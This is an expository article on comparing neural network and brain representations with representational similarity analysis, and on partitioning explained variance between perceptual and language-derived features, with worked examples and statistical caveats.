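# Testing Whether a Neural Network's Internal Representations Track Perceptual or Semantic Features

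## Internal representations and how two of them are compared

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers. Two inputs can produce similar numbers because they look or sound alike or because they mean similar things, and it is often hard to tell which. Neuroscientists face the same problem with patterns of brain activity, and psychologists face it with people's judgements of similarity. Researchers in all three fields use representational similarity analysis (RSA), which describes a system with a table of how differently it responds to each pair of inputs in a set. They can build one table of differences in the inputs' appearance and another of differences in their meaning, then check which one the system's table resembles.

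### Activations, layers and embeddings

A network consists of units in successive layers. In the simplest design, each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts the weights. The numbers that the units produce in response to an input are called activations. If a researcher runs N inputs through a network and records a layer of D units, the result is a table with N rows and D columns, which *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines as the layer's representation. Each row holds the layer's response to one input, and each column holds one unit's responses to all the inputs. A brain recording yields the same kind of table, with columns for neurons or for voxels, the small cubes of tissue in which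 functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen. An embedding is also a row of numbers, which a trained model assigns to a word, a text or an image. It often consists of the activations of one of the model's last layers.

In the broader sense that also covers people, a representation is the pattern of activations, brain responses or judgements by which a system distinguishes a set of inputs. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe it as a space with one axis for each neuron, where each input is a point and the distances between points show which distinctions the system makes. Calling something a representation does not imply that the system acts on those distinctions. Guassi Moreira and Silvers (2025), in *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, require only that a later process could use the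 information, whether or not the brain does.

The units in a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so comparing two networks column by column, unit 1 with unit 1, is not meaningful. Swapping two units in a layer along with their weights leaves the network's computation unchanged. In language models, units can be mixed as well as reordered. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, rotates the activations that one layer passes to the next and adjusts the neighbouring weights to compensate. Each coordinate then combines what several coordinates carried before, but the model's output is the same for every input.

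Other units lack this freedom because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, so one can at least search for a matching unit in the other network. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five versions of the language model GPT-2 that differed in their random starting point. Over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), only 1–5% of the units responded consistently to the same inputs across versions. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) found a share of 5.7% at the latest of three points in training, or 11.3% with a looser threshold and 2.4% with a stricter one. Switching off these few units changed the model's predictions far more than switching off all the others, but a comparison that relied on them would still leave out most of the network. When a network is compared with a brain, the columns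 are not even the same kind of thing, because a voxel pools the activity of very many neurons.

### Perceptual, semantic and language-derived features

Perceptual features are properties of how an input looks, sounds, tastes or feels, such as colour, shape or pitch. They need not match what a camera records, since two photographs of one cup from different angles differ in almost every pixel but show the same shape. The review *Examining Similarity Structure* describes an fMRI experiment with novel objects. In that experiment, activity in the lateral occipital complex, a part of visual cortex that responds to shape, followed the similarities that people perceived more closely than the similarities between pixels. A perceptual table built from pixels and one built from people's ratings of shape can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same system.

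Semantic features are properties of what an input is or means, such as its category, use or associations. No instrument measures these directly, so researchers commonly substitute language-derived features, which are computed from text, usually as the embedding of an object's name or of a picture's caption or description. These are an imperfect substitute because people also write about how things look.

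"Perceptual" and "semantic" describe what a feature is about, while "language-derived" describes the data from which a model learnt it. A model can learn perceptual features from language and semantic features without it. For example, a model trained only on text may place "lemon" near "canary" because both words often appear with "yellow", so it has learnt a feature about colour from language. A vision network trained only on unlabelled images may group dogs with cats and hammers with screwdrivers, which is a grouping by category, although the network may have relied on visual cues such as fur and metal. If a text embedding predicts a network's responses well, the finding supports a claim about language-derived features but leaves open whether the network tracks meaning.

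### Representational similarity analysis

RSA began as a way to compare representations without matching their units. Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed in 1970 that the relations between inner representations should correspond to the relations between the things they stand for, so that similar things have similar representations. They called this second-order isomorphism. A representation need not resemble the thing itself, so nothing in the brain has to turn yellow when a person thinks of a lemon. Schütt and colleagues (2023) trace the idea of representational geometry to that paper and to work by Shimon Edelman in 1998. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, developed the idea into a general method for neuroscience, where a model's units, single-cell recordings and fMRI voxels do not match one to one. They proposed comparing tables of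 dissimilarities instead. Their first demonstration compared computational models of widely differing complexity with fMRI responses to pictures of objects, measured in early visual cortex and in the fusiform face area (a region that responds strongly to faces).

The analysis begins with the same set of inputs for both systems. A set of n inputs gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four objects give 6 pairs, and the 92 images used for the simulations in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) give 4,186. The choice of inputs limits what the analysis can find. If every picture shows an animal, the analysis cannot show whether the system separates animals from tools.

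The researcher records the network's responses at a chosen layer, and the result holds only for that layer. A language model produces a vector of activations for every token, so for a phrase the researcher must also choose whether to average the vectors or use only the last token's.

The researcher then computes a distance between the two rows of each pair. Three distances are common:

- Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two patterns.
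- Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them.
- Correlation distance is 1 minus their Pearson correlation across units, which amounts to cosine distance after one has subtracted from each pattern its own mean.

Patterns of activity across three units can show how cosine, correlation and Euclidean distance differ. The patterns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) differ only in strength, so their cosine and correlation distances are both 0, while their Euclidean distance is 3.74. The patterns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4) differ by a constant, which gives a correlation distance of 0, a cosine distance of 0.007 and a Euclidean distance of 1.73. If a network responds to a blurred photograph with the usual pattern at half strength, only the Euclidean distance between the two responses is above 0.

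The choice of distance also determines which rearrangements of a network leave the result unchanged. Klabunde and colleagues explain that reordering or rotating the axes preserves both Euclidean distances and angles, so Euclidean and cosine distances are the same in all of Karasan's rotated models. Stretching some axes more than others preserves neither. Correlation distance, though popular, can change under rotation because it depends on the mean across units, which depends on the axes. It does not change under rotations that keep the direction of that mean fixed. Models with layer normalisation, which centres and rescales the activations, permit only such rotations, while those with the simpler root-mean-square normalisation also permit others.

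Language models' activations often contain a few units with enormous values, which can dominate the cosine distance. The patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but adding a third unit that responds to both inputs with 1,000 raises it to 0.999999. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) describes how Timkey and van Schijndel, who named these units "rogue dimensions" in 2021, corrected the cosine by standardising every unit to the same mean and spread. This has to be done before the matrix is computed, because a linear rescaling of the finished matrix cannot change a Pearson or a rank correlation, as *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) points out. That study, which compares models by the cosines between their activations for 21 emotions, kept the raw cosine and treated one model with extremely crowded activations as a separate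 case. A drawback of standardising is that it gives a unit that barely varies as much weight as one that varies a great deal.

The choice of distance measure can even affect which kind of meaning a comparison detects. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compared two measures on a language model's representations of concepts, using human data as the reference. Cosine similarity captured semantic similarity, such as that between a lemon and a lime. Rank correlation between the patterns also reflected association, such as that between a lemon and tea.

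The distances go into a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), with one row and one column for each input. The matrix is symmetric, and its diagonal holds zeros because an input does not differ from itself. The analysis therefore keeps only the triangle above the diagonal. Including the diagonal would usually raise the correlation between two systems' matrices, because both have zeros there.

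The last step is to correlate the two lists of distances. Pearson correlation measures how closely they follow a straight line. Spearman correlation first replaces each distance with its rank, so two representations count as similar when they "rank pairs of points in the same order", as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) puts it. Nili and colleagues recommend ranks for brain data because fMRI may distort the distances nonlinearly. They also warn that Spearman correlation gives too high a score to tables with many ties, such as one that contains only "same category" and "different category". In their simulation, two category tables scored higher than the table used to generate the data. Kendall's τ_A takes the number of pairs of values that are in the same order in both lists, subtracts the number in opposite order, and divides by the total number of pairs. It ranked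 the true table first.

### A tennis ball, a lemon, a banana and a baseball bat

The tennis ball and the lemon belong together in appearance, since both are small, yellow and roundish, and so do the banana and the baseball bat, since both are long. Grouping by meaning instead puts the lemon with the banana, as fruit, and the ball with the bat, as sports equipment. A 0 stands for a pair that belongs together and a 1 for a pair that does not. The last column gives the distances for an imaginary network.

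| Pair | Appearance | Meaning | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ball – lemon | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| ball – banana | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| ball – bat | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| lemon – banana | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| lemon – bat | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| banana – bat | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

The network's column has a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with appearance and −0.09 with meaning. The Spearman correlations are 0.83 and 0. The network's two smallest distances belong to the two pairs that look alike, but its Spearman correlation with appearance is still below 1 because the appearance column does not rank the other four pairs against one another. Even with six pairs, the treatment of ties can change which table scores higher. For example, a rival table could rank all six pairs in the network's order, except with first and second, third and fourth, and fifth and sixth swapped. Its Spearman correlation with the network would be 0.83,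 the same as for appearance, but its τ_A would be higher, at 0.60 compared with 0.53.

Appearance and meaning correlate at −0.5, even though the design crosses them evenly, because the set is so small that no two objects are alike in both. With two objects of each kind, eight in all, the correlation weakens to −0.17.

Six distances are also far too few to support a conclusion. They are not independent, since each object takes part in three of them, so the usual test shuffles the object names and recomputes the correlation many times. But four objects can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so a random shuffle would reproduce the correlation of 0.87 one time in three. Nili and colleagues require at least 20 inputs for this test.

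### The noise ceiling

People disagree with one another, and brain recordings vary from one session to the next, so no table can correlate perfectly with all the data. The noise ceiling is the score that the true table would reach given that noise. Because the true table is unknown, Nili and colleagues bracket its score between two estimates. For the upper estimate, they average all participants' tables and correlate each participant's table with the average. No other table could score higher, but this estimate is too high because the average includes each participant's own noise. For the lower estimate, they correlate each participant's table with the average of the others, which excludes that participant's noise but is too low because the average rests on less data.

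Suppose three people rank the six pairs from most to least alike. In the order of the table above, their ranks are 1, 6, 4, 3, 5, 2 for the first person, 2, 5, 6, 3, 4, 1 for the second and 1, 4, 5, 2, 6, 3 for the third. Their correlations with the average of all three are 0.93, 0.89 and 0.89, so the upper estimate of the ceiling is 0.91. Their correlations with the average of the other two are 0.85, 0.76 and 0.76, so the lower estimate is 0.79. Appearance scores 0.76 on average, just below the ceiling, and meaning scores −0.14. Most of appearance's shortfall from 1 therefore comes from disagreement between the people. Better measurement can raise a ceiling that is far below 1, but a better model cannot.

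Networks, by contrast, are "fully observable and deterministic", as Nandan and colleagues put it. The same input gives the same activations every time, so the ceiling for a single trained network is 1. Networks of the same type do vary, because training from a different random start produces a different matrix. For a claim about a type of network, a researcher can therefore treat separately trained copies as the participants and estimate a ceiling in the same way.

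### When appearance and meaning go together

The four objects above are an unusual selection because appearance and meaning group them differently. If a lime replaced the tennis ball and a cricket bat replaced the banana, the lime and the lemon would look alike and both be fruit, and the two bats would look alike and both belong to sport. The appearance and meaning columns would then be identical, so the network would have the same correlation with both.

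Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, illustrate the same problem with apples. If a variety is green until it ripens and then turns red, a brain response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. They propose using a variety that can be green even when ripe, so that the experimenter can change one property and hold the other fixed. The hidden property may also be missing from both tables. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) compares people's choices of the odd word out with the distances in five word-embedding and language models, and attributes the agreement to concreteness, the degree to which a word names something one can see or touch. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues examine some of RSA's other weak points in *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using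 Representational Similarity Analysis*, but this problem affects nearly every study that uses natural images.

Ordinary photographs lie between the two sets of four. Animals tend to have legs, eyes and fur, tools tend to have handles, and fruit is mostly round. If the appearance and meaning tables for a set of photographs correlate at 0.7, a network whose own table matched the appearance table exactly would still correlate at 0.7 with the meaning table. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to put both tables into one analysis and measure how much of the network's table each explains that the other does not.

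## Dividing explained variance between perceptual and language-derived features

Multiple regression puts both tables into one analysis. It predicts each distance in the table to be explained, the target, from the distances that the perceptual matrix P and the language-derived matrix S give for the same two inputs:

predicted distance = a + b × distance in P + c × distance in S

The regression uses the same values of a, b and c for every pair, namely those that minimize the sum of the squared errors. R², the share of the target's variance that the prediction explains, is 1 minus the ratio of that sum to the sum of the target's squared deviations from its mean. With P as the only predictor, R² is the square of the Pearson correlation between P and the target, so a correlation of 0.60 gives an R² of 0.36. Marrazzo, Pimpini and colleagues (2026), in *Representational structure of perceived food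 attributes in human occipitotemporal cortex*, replaced all distances with their ranks before fitting, so the same calculation uses Spearman correlations instead.

### The formulas and a worked example

Variance partitioning, also known as commonality analysis, fits the target three times: on P, on S and on both together. The three scores, R²(P), R²(S) and R²(P,S), give three parts:

- unique P = R²(P,S) − R²(S)
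- unique S = R²(P,S) − R²(P)
- shared = R²(P) + R²(S) − R²(P,S)

Unique P is the increase in R² when P is added to S, and unique S is the increase when S is added to P. R²(P) is the sum of unique P and the shared part, and R²(S) is the sum of unique S and the shared part. Adding R²(P) and R²(S) therefore includes the shared part twice, while R²(P,S) includes each part once, so the shared part equals R²(P) + R²(S) − R²(P,S). The remaining variance, 1 − R²(P,S), is unexplained.

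Ecologists used this arithmetic before neuroscientists did. Neighbouring sites tend to have similar soil and water, so a species may be common at several of them because the conditions suit it or because it spread from one to the next. Borcard, Legendre and Drapeau (1992), in *Partialling out the Spatial Component of Ecological Variation*, divided the variation in species counts into an environmental part, a spatial part, a part shared by the two and an undetermined remainder. They tried the method on mites in a peat blanket, forest plants and aquatic bacteria. Legendre (2008), in *Studying beta diversity*, reported 603 papers that had used or cited it. In neuroscience, Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015), in *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, partitioned the variance in fMRI responses to photographs in the same way, and Groen, Greene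 and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity*, partitioned the variance in dissimilarity matrices for scenes.

Suppose that the target correlates at 0.60 with P and at 0.50 with S. Alone, P explains 0.36 of the variance and S explains 0.25. What they explain together also depends on r, the correlation between P and S:

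R²(P,S) = (0.60² + 0.50² − 2 × 0.60 × 0.50 × r) / (1 − r²)

| r between P and S | R²(P,S) | Unique P | Unique S | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The target's correlations with P (0.60) and S (0.50) are the same in every row, yet the unique part of S ranges from 0.40 to almost zero. When P and S are uncorrelated, the unique part of each equals the variance it explains alone. At r = 0.40, a network that tracked only P would still correlate with S at 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, because S resembles P. The actual correlation is 0.50, so S explains some variance that P does not, and its unique part is 0.08. At r = 0.80, the same network would correlate with S at 0.48, which is so close to the observed 0.50 that the unique part of S is only 0.001. P has a larger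 unique part because a network that tracked only S would correlate with P at 0.40, well below the observed 0.60.

### Shared variance belongs to neither candidate

At r = 0.80, a quarter of the target's variance is shared. The regression can predict this quarter equally well from appearance or from language, and the three scores do not determine which of them the network uses. Calling the shared variance "perceptual" or "semantic" requires a further argument or better inputs.

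If S measures meaning well and adds nothing once P is in the regression, it is reasonable to conclude that appearance is sufficient. But S is usually an imperfect stand-in for meaning, which can make even the unique parts misleading. Suppose that a network tracks meaning alone, and that its table correlates at 0.80 with a perfect table of meaning. The appearance table (P) and the caption embeddings (S) each correlate at 0.70 with the perfect table, with unrelated errors. P and S then both correlate at 0.56 with the network's table and at 0.49 with each other. The partition gives each of them a unique part of 0.11 and puts 0.21 in the shared part. P has a unique part even though the network does not track appearance, because P captures aspects of meaning that the captions miss.

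Noise in the target does less harm because it multiplies the target's correlations with P and with S by the same factor, so all three parts shrink in proportion. A researcher can correct for this by dividing each part by the noise ceiling, expressed as variance. Han, Chauhan and colleagues (2024), in *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision*, found a ceiling correlation of 0.75 at best, or 0.56 as variance. Their best pair of candidate tables explained 0.22 of the variance, almost 40% of what any model could have explained.

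Choosing stimuli whose features are less correlated is the more convincing remedy. Groen and colleagues had three tables for scenes, based on what people do in them, which objects they contain and how a vision network responds to them. They drew 10,000 random sets of 30 scene categories, then kept drawing until they found a set with lower correlations among the tables than any of the first 10,000. Such sets still use natural photographs, so some correlation remains, but the features share less of the explained variance.

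Without such a selection, the shared component can be larger than everything else combined. *Birds in the Himalayas*, a study of how the mix of bird species changes with elevation, found a shared component of 0.756 for environmental and spatial factors, compared with 0.093 for environment alone and 0.084 for space alone. The study concludes that environment explained more than space, but a difference of 0.009 is weak evidence for this when the shared 0.756 could be attributed to either.

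Discarding the shared variance in effect assumes that the candidate had no role in it, so it doesn't solve the problem. *Inconsistent response of taxonomic groups to space and environment* notes that ecologists who report only the purely environmental part may underestimate the effect of the environment. For some questions, the shared variance is the quantity of interest. *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior* tests which layer of a vision network best explains the variance that brain activity shares with people's reaction times.

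### Why the shared part can be negative

The shared part can be negative, as in the table's first row (−0.15), so the two overlapping circles that textbooks and papers usually draw cannot always represent the partition. The value is negative when adding a predictor to the model raises R² by more than that predictor achieves alone, because the two separate R² values then add up to less than the joint R². Statisticians call this suppression.

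The tennis ball, lemon, banana and baseball bat give an example of negative shared variance. Appearance and meaning correlated at −0.5 for these four objects. The imaginary network's table correlated at 0.87 with appearance and −0.09 with meaning, so the network seemed to ignore meaning. Appearance alone explains 0.76 of the variance, meaning alone explains less than 0.01, and together they explain 0.92. Meaning therefore uniquely explains 0.16, and the shared part is −0.15.

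The overall correlation with meaning is near 0 because the two pairs that look alike, ball with lemon and banana with bat, are close together in the network (0.2 and 0.3) although they differ in meaning. Among the four pairs that look different, the network's distances do follow meaning, with pairs of the same kind closer together (0.5 and 0.7) than the others (0.8 and 0.9). A regression that includes both appearance and meaning can account for the look-alikes and pick up this pattern. Six distances prove nothing about a real network, but the example shows that a correlation near 0 does not rule out meaning explaining a unique part of the variance.

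Suppression can also produce a unique part for a feature that the network does not track. Suppose that a table of pixel differences mixes the appearance of objects with that of their backgrounds, and that the network ignores backgrounds. The pixel table correlates at 0.60 with the target, a table of the backgrounds alone correlates at 0 with it, and the two tables correlate at 0.50 with each other. The pixel table explains 0.36 of the variance on its own, but both together explain 0.48, which gives the background table a unique part of 0.12. This happens because the regression gives the background table a weight of −0.40, which subtracts background differences from the pixel table. Taken literally, the negative weight would mean that the network treats inputs as more alike when their backgrounds differ, so anyone who reports a unique part should also check the sign of the weight.

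Marrazzo and colleagues found statistical suppression in V1, the first area of visual cortex. They had tables of how many calories people thought 96 pictured foods contained and how healthy people thought the foods were, and the two tables correlated at 0.87. Their correlations with the brain's table in V1 were both near zero, at −0.007 for calories and −0.026 for health. When the researchers controlled for health, calories had a small but statistically reliable correlation of 0.032. This change is mostly arithmetic. The calorie correlation expected from health alone was −0.026 × 0.87 = −0.023, and the observed value was 0.016 higher. Dividing that difference by about 0.49, the fraction of the calorie table's spread left after removing health, doubles it to 0.032. The researchers did not conclude that V1 represents calories.

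Some analysts replace negative parts with 0. Legendre recommends this for the small negative values that arise from correcting R² for the number of predictors. Replacing a value like −0.15 is misleading, because the parts in the first row would then add up to 0.91 (0.51 + 0.40), although P and S together explain only 0.76.

### Entering the candidates in a fixed order

Some studies enter the predictors one at a time and credit each with the increase in explained variance when it is added. The first predictor is credited with its unique part and the shared part, and the second with only its unique part. At r = 0.80, entering P first gives appearance 0.36 and language 0.00, while entering S first gives language 0.25 and appearance 0.11. The data, the regressions and the total of 0.36 are the same in both cases, but a researcher who entered P first would describe the network as purely perceptual,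 and one who entered S first would describe it as mostly semantic.

When the shared part is negative, a feature set receives less of the explained variance if it enters first. At r = −0.20, P receives 0.36 if it enters first and 0.51 if it enters second.

A fixed order can be justified as a strict test of the candidate entered last. If adding S still improves the prediction once P is in the model, the improvement does not come from the perceptual features in P. However, the shared variance assigned to P because it entered first is not evidence for P. Averaging the two orders gives each candidate half of the shared part, which at r = 0.40 would result in 0.275 for P and 0.165 for S, but no property of the data justifies an even split.

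"Hierarchical regression" commonly means entering predictors in sequence, but Groen and colleagues and Han and colleagues use the term for comparing a full model with models that each lack one candidate, so the order of predictors does not affect their results.

### Three or more candidates

With a third candidate, there are seven regressions (one with all three candidates, three with a pair and three with a single candidate), and the explained variance divides into seven parts. Suppose we add K, a table that records only whether two inputs belong to the same category, to the case of r = 0.40, and that K correlates at 0.40 with the target, 0.20 with P and 0.60 with S. The new scores are R²(K) = 0.160, R²(P,K) = 0.442, R²(S,K) = 0.266 and R²(P,S,K) = 0.463.

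| Part | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P only | R²(P,S,K) − R²(S,K) | 0.197 |
| S only | R²(P,S,K) − R²(P,K) | 0.021 |
| K only | R²(P,S,K) − R²(P,S) | 0.022 |
| P and S, without K | R²(P,K) + R²(S,K) − R²(K) − R²(P,S,K) | 0.085 |
| P and K, without S | R²(P,S) + R²(S,K) − R²(S) − R²(P,S,K) | −0.007 |
| S and K, without P | R²(P,S) + R²(P,K) − R²(P) − R²(P,S,K) | 0.059 |
| All three | R²(P) + R²(S) + R²(K) − R²(P,S) − R²(P,K) − R²(S,K) + R²(P,S,K) | 0.085 |

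Adding the category table K reduced the unique part of S from 0.08 to 0.02, although the network and S stayed the same. K also explains most of what S explained beyond appearance, 0.059 out of 0.080. "Unique" therefore always means unique among the candidates in the analysis, and a candidate that nobody thought of may account for any unique part. The unique part of P rose slightly when K was added, by the 0.007 that appears as a negative value in the results table.

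The number of parts roughly doubles with each added candidate, reaching 511 with nine. Han and colleagues, who had nine, calculated only the unique part for the candidate of interest, by subtracting the score of a model without that candidate from the score of the full model. This takes only two regressions but leaves the shared parts uncalculated. Marrazzo and colleagues instead added or removed four visual tables together as one block, which left them with three candidates. Blocks suit a comparison of perceptual with language-derived features because it matters little whether colour or shape explains the variance within the perceptual block.

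### Partial correlation and the residual method

Partial correlation answers a narrower question: do the target and S still correlate once one has removed from both of them whatever P can predict? With r(T,S) for the correlation between target and S, and so on, the formula is:

partial correlation of T and S given P = (r(T,S) − r(T,P) × r(P,S)) / √((1 − r(T,P)²) × (1 − r(P,S)²))

In the running example, the partial correlation for S, controlling for P, is 0.35 at r = 0.40 and 0.04 at r = 0.80. Its square is the unique part of S divided by the variance that P leaves unexplained, which at r = 0.40 is 0.08 / 0.64, or about 0.13. The squares for P and S cannot be added because they are fractions of different quantities. At r = −0.20 they are 0.68 for P and 0.63 for S, which sum to more than 1. Partial correlation also doesn't measure the shared part. At r = 0.80, the 0.04 does not show that S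 explains a quarter of the variance, nearly all of it shared with P.

Partial correlation keeps the sign of a relationship, which variance partitioning loses. The background table above has a partial correlation of −0.43 with the network, which looks suspicious, but its unique part of 0.12 looks normal. This is a good reason to run both analyses, as Groen and colleagues did. Ecologists used a similar pairing from the start. Borcard and colleagues compared their partition with partial Mantel tests, which are partial correlations between distance matrices.

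The residual method performs the removal as a separate step. The researcher regresses something on P, keeps the residuals, which are the errors of that regression, and analyses these in place of the original. The result depends on what one takes residuals of:

- If one removes P from both the target and S, the correlation between the residuals is the partial correlation. Marrazzo and colleagues did this with ranks, as a control that they kept apart from the partition.
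- If one removes P only from S, the squared correlation with the untouched target is the unique part of S. Legendre describes partial regression in this form.
- If one removes P only from the target, the result is too small. S still contains the variation that it has in common with P, and this variation no longer has a counterpart in the target.

The error in the last case can be large. At r = 0.80, removing S from the target and correlating the remainder with P would put the unique part of P at 0.04 of the total variance, when the correct value is 0.11. This method multiplies the correct value by 1 − r², so the underestimate becomes more severe as the candidates become more alike, which is when researchers most want to separate them.

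One can also take the residuals of each unit's activations and then compute the distances from them. This is no longer equivalent to any of the formulas, because a dissimilarity matrix is not a linear function of the activations. Every form of the residual method assigns the shared variance to the features that were removed, just as entering those features first does. The method can show that something remains after removing P, but a small remainder does not show that S was unimportant.

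### Predicting responses without dissimilarity matrices

The partition works for any regression, so the target can also be the response of a single unit, voxel or electrode to each input, rather than a table of distances, with the features themselves as predictors. Lescroart and colleagues described each photograph by 33 numbers: nine for the amount of coarse and fine detail at different orientations, five for the distance to the main objects and 19 for the kinds of things in view. They fitted one weight per number for every voxel, used the weights to predict responses to photographs not used in the fitting, and partitioned the accuracy of those predictions.

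Direct regression tests whether a candidate contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, while RSA tests whether the candidate arranges the inputs as the network does. A language-derived candidate can easily pass the first test and fail the second, because the two methods weight features differently. Regression gives every feature its own weight. RSA compares dissimilarity matrices, so each candidate receives one weight and its features count only as much as they do in the distance measure. For example, a text embedding may encode colour in a few of its several hundred numbers. These hardly affect the distances between embeddings, but a regression can use them to predict a unit that responds to yellow.

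The separate weights also affect when shared variance arises. Lescroart and colleagues explain that if one perceptual feature correlates with one language-derived feature, this creates shared variance mainly when the response depends on those two features. If the response depends on other, uncorrelated features from the two sets, the correlated features receive small weights and each set explains its own part of the variance. Two feature sets can therefore be correlated without sharing much explained variance.

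With hundreds of features per input, ordinary regression fits noise. Ridge regression limits this by adding a penalty to the squared errors, equal to a constant α times the sum of the squared weights, so a feature keeps a large weight only if it reduces the errors enough. Lescroart and colleagues avoided the penalty because it complicates the partition, and they could do without it because they had only 33 features. A single α is a poor compromise when a model combines five perceptual features with a thousand embedding dimensions, and a joint model with a badly chosen penalty may predict worse than one of the sets alone. The overlap calculated in the partition would then be an artifact of the poor fit.

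Banded ridge regression gives each feature set its own penalty. It minimises

‖y − X_P β_P − X_S β_S‖² + α_P ‖β_P‖² + α_S ‖β_S‖²

where y holds the responses, X_P and X_S hold the features, and β_P and β_S hold the weights. If the features in S are useless, a very large α_S pushes their weights towards 0 and the joint model comes close to the model with P alone. Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, used this method to divide the responses of electrodes in the human brain between acoustic features, linguistic features and the activations of speech models, trying 20 values of α between 1 and 1,000 for each set.

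### Overfitting and cross-validation

R² rises whenever a regression gains a predictor, even a random one. With n inputs and m random features, the average R² is m/(n − 1), so a text embedding of 300 numbers will explain about 30% of the variance of pure noise across 1,000 inputs. The unique part of a large feature set contains much of this spurious gain. The adjusted R² subtracts it on average:

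adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − m − 1)

In this example the correction turns 0.30 back into 0, and it also matters in practice. In *Influence of Spatial Scale on Structure of Soil Bacterial Communities*, environmental factors explained 73% of the variance by the ordinary R² and 54% by the adjusted one. Adjusted parts can fall slightly below 0. In *Environmental factors prevail over dispersal constraints in determining the distribution and assembly*, a study of caddisflies in mountain lakes, the east-to-west trend had an adjusted R² of 0.072 on its own but a unique part of −0.004, so the other predictors accounted for all the variance it explained.

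The adjustment in this form does not apply to ridge regression, because the penalty constrains the weights. Cross-validation is more general. It fits the weights on some of the inputs, scores the predictions on the rest, and repeats this until every input has been scored once. All the regressions in the variance partition must use the same split of the inputs. The penalties must be chosen using only the fitting group, or the scores will be too high.

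Researchers must divide the inputs, rather than the pairs, between fitting and scoring. If a researcher with 20 inputs sets aside five for scoring, the remaining 15 give 105 pairs for fitting and the five give 10 pairs for scoring. The other 75 pairs go unused because they combine an input from each group. A random split of the 190 pairs would use them all, but nearly every scored pair would contain inputs already used in fitting. Recordings over time raise a similar difficulty because neighbouring moments resemble each other, so Shimizu and colleagues cut their half-hour of speech into five continuous stretches.

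R² can be negative on new inputs, because a bad prediction can be worse than the mean. Unique parts can then be negative too, which is impossible when ordinary regression is scored on the data used to fit it. Shimizu and colleagues set negative scores to 0, which is common but not always harmless. Suppose that P scores 0.05, S scores −0.03 and both together score 0.04. With the raw values, the shared part is −0.02 and the unique part of P is 0.07. With S set to 0, the shared part is 0.01 and the unique part of P is 0.04. When scores are this low, setting negative ones to 0 can change even the sign of the shared part.

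### Permutation and bootstrap over inputs

Twenty inputs give 190 pairwise distances, but these aren't independent, because one unusual input can shift all 19 distances that involve it. If they were independent, a correlation of 0.14 would be significant at the usual 5% level. In the worst case, each distance is the sum of two numbers, one for each input, so the 190 distances contain no more information than 20 observations and the threshold rises to 0.44. Real data fall somewhere between these cases, but standard software given a list of 190 numbers uses the lower threshold.

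The remedy is to shuffle the names of the inputs, as for a single correlation, then rerun all the regressions after each shuffle and count how often a part of the explained variance is at least as large as the real one. Shuffling the 190 distances separately would be wrong because it would destroy the dependence between pairs, which the test is meant to preserve.

A small part of the explained variance can be significant when a larger one is not. In the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, a region that responds to objects, Marrazzo and colleagues found that perceived calories uniquely explained 0.15% of the variance (p = 0.51). The part that calories shared with health and visual features was only 0.04%, but it was significant (p < 0.001). Unique parts cannot be negative in an ordinary regression, so every shuffled table has a small positive one, and about half of the shuffles did as well as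 the calorie table. Shared parts can have either sign and stay very close to 0 under shuffling, so even 0.04% is unusual. Because only shared parts can be negative, the researchers used one-sided tests for unique parts and two-sided tests for shared parts.

Legendre lists the shared part as untestable because it results from subtraction and is not the outcome of any single regression. Shuffling the labels does give it a p-value, but only for the broad hypothesis that the target is unrelated to all of the candidates. Rejecting that hypothesis does not show an overlap between two features that both matter to the network. Unique parts have the same problem, because shuffling the labels breaks the target's links with both P and S, while the question is usually whether S adds anything when P is known to matter. For unique parts, Legendre solves this by permuting residuals, which keeps what P predicts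 of the target and shuffles only the remainder.

The bootstrap can estimate how precise each part is. It draws 20 inputs at random, with replacement, from the original 20, calculates the partition for this new set, and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the results form an approximate confidence interval. A typical draw contains about 13 different inputs, some of them more than once. Two copies of the same input have a distance of 0 in every table, so these pairs have to be left out, or they will make the tables look more alike than they are. If unique P exceeds unique S in nearly all the draws, the difference probably does not depend on a few of the inputs.

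Groen and colleagues tested their partial correlations across participants, which indicates whether the result would hold for other people viewing the same scenes, but not whether it would hold for other scenes. Resampling the scenes would test that. For a single trained network, whose activations contain no noise, the choice of inputs is the only source of uncertainty.

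## Simulations and trained networks in which the right answer is known

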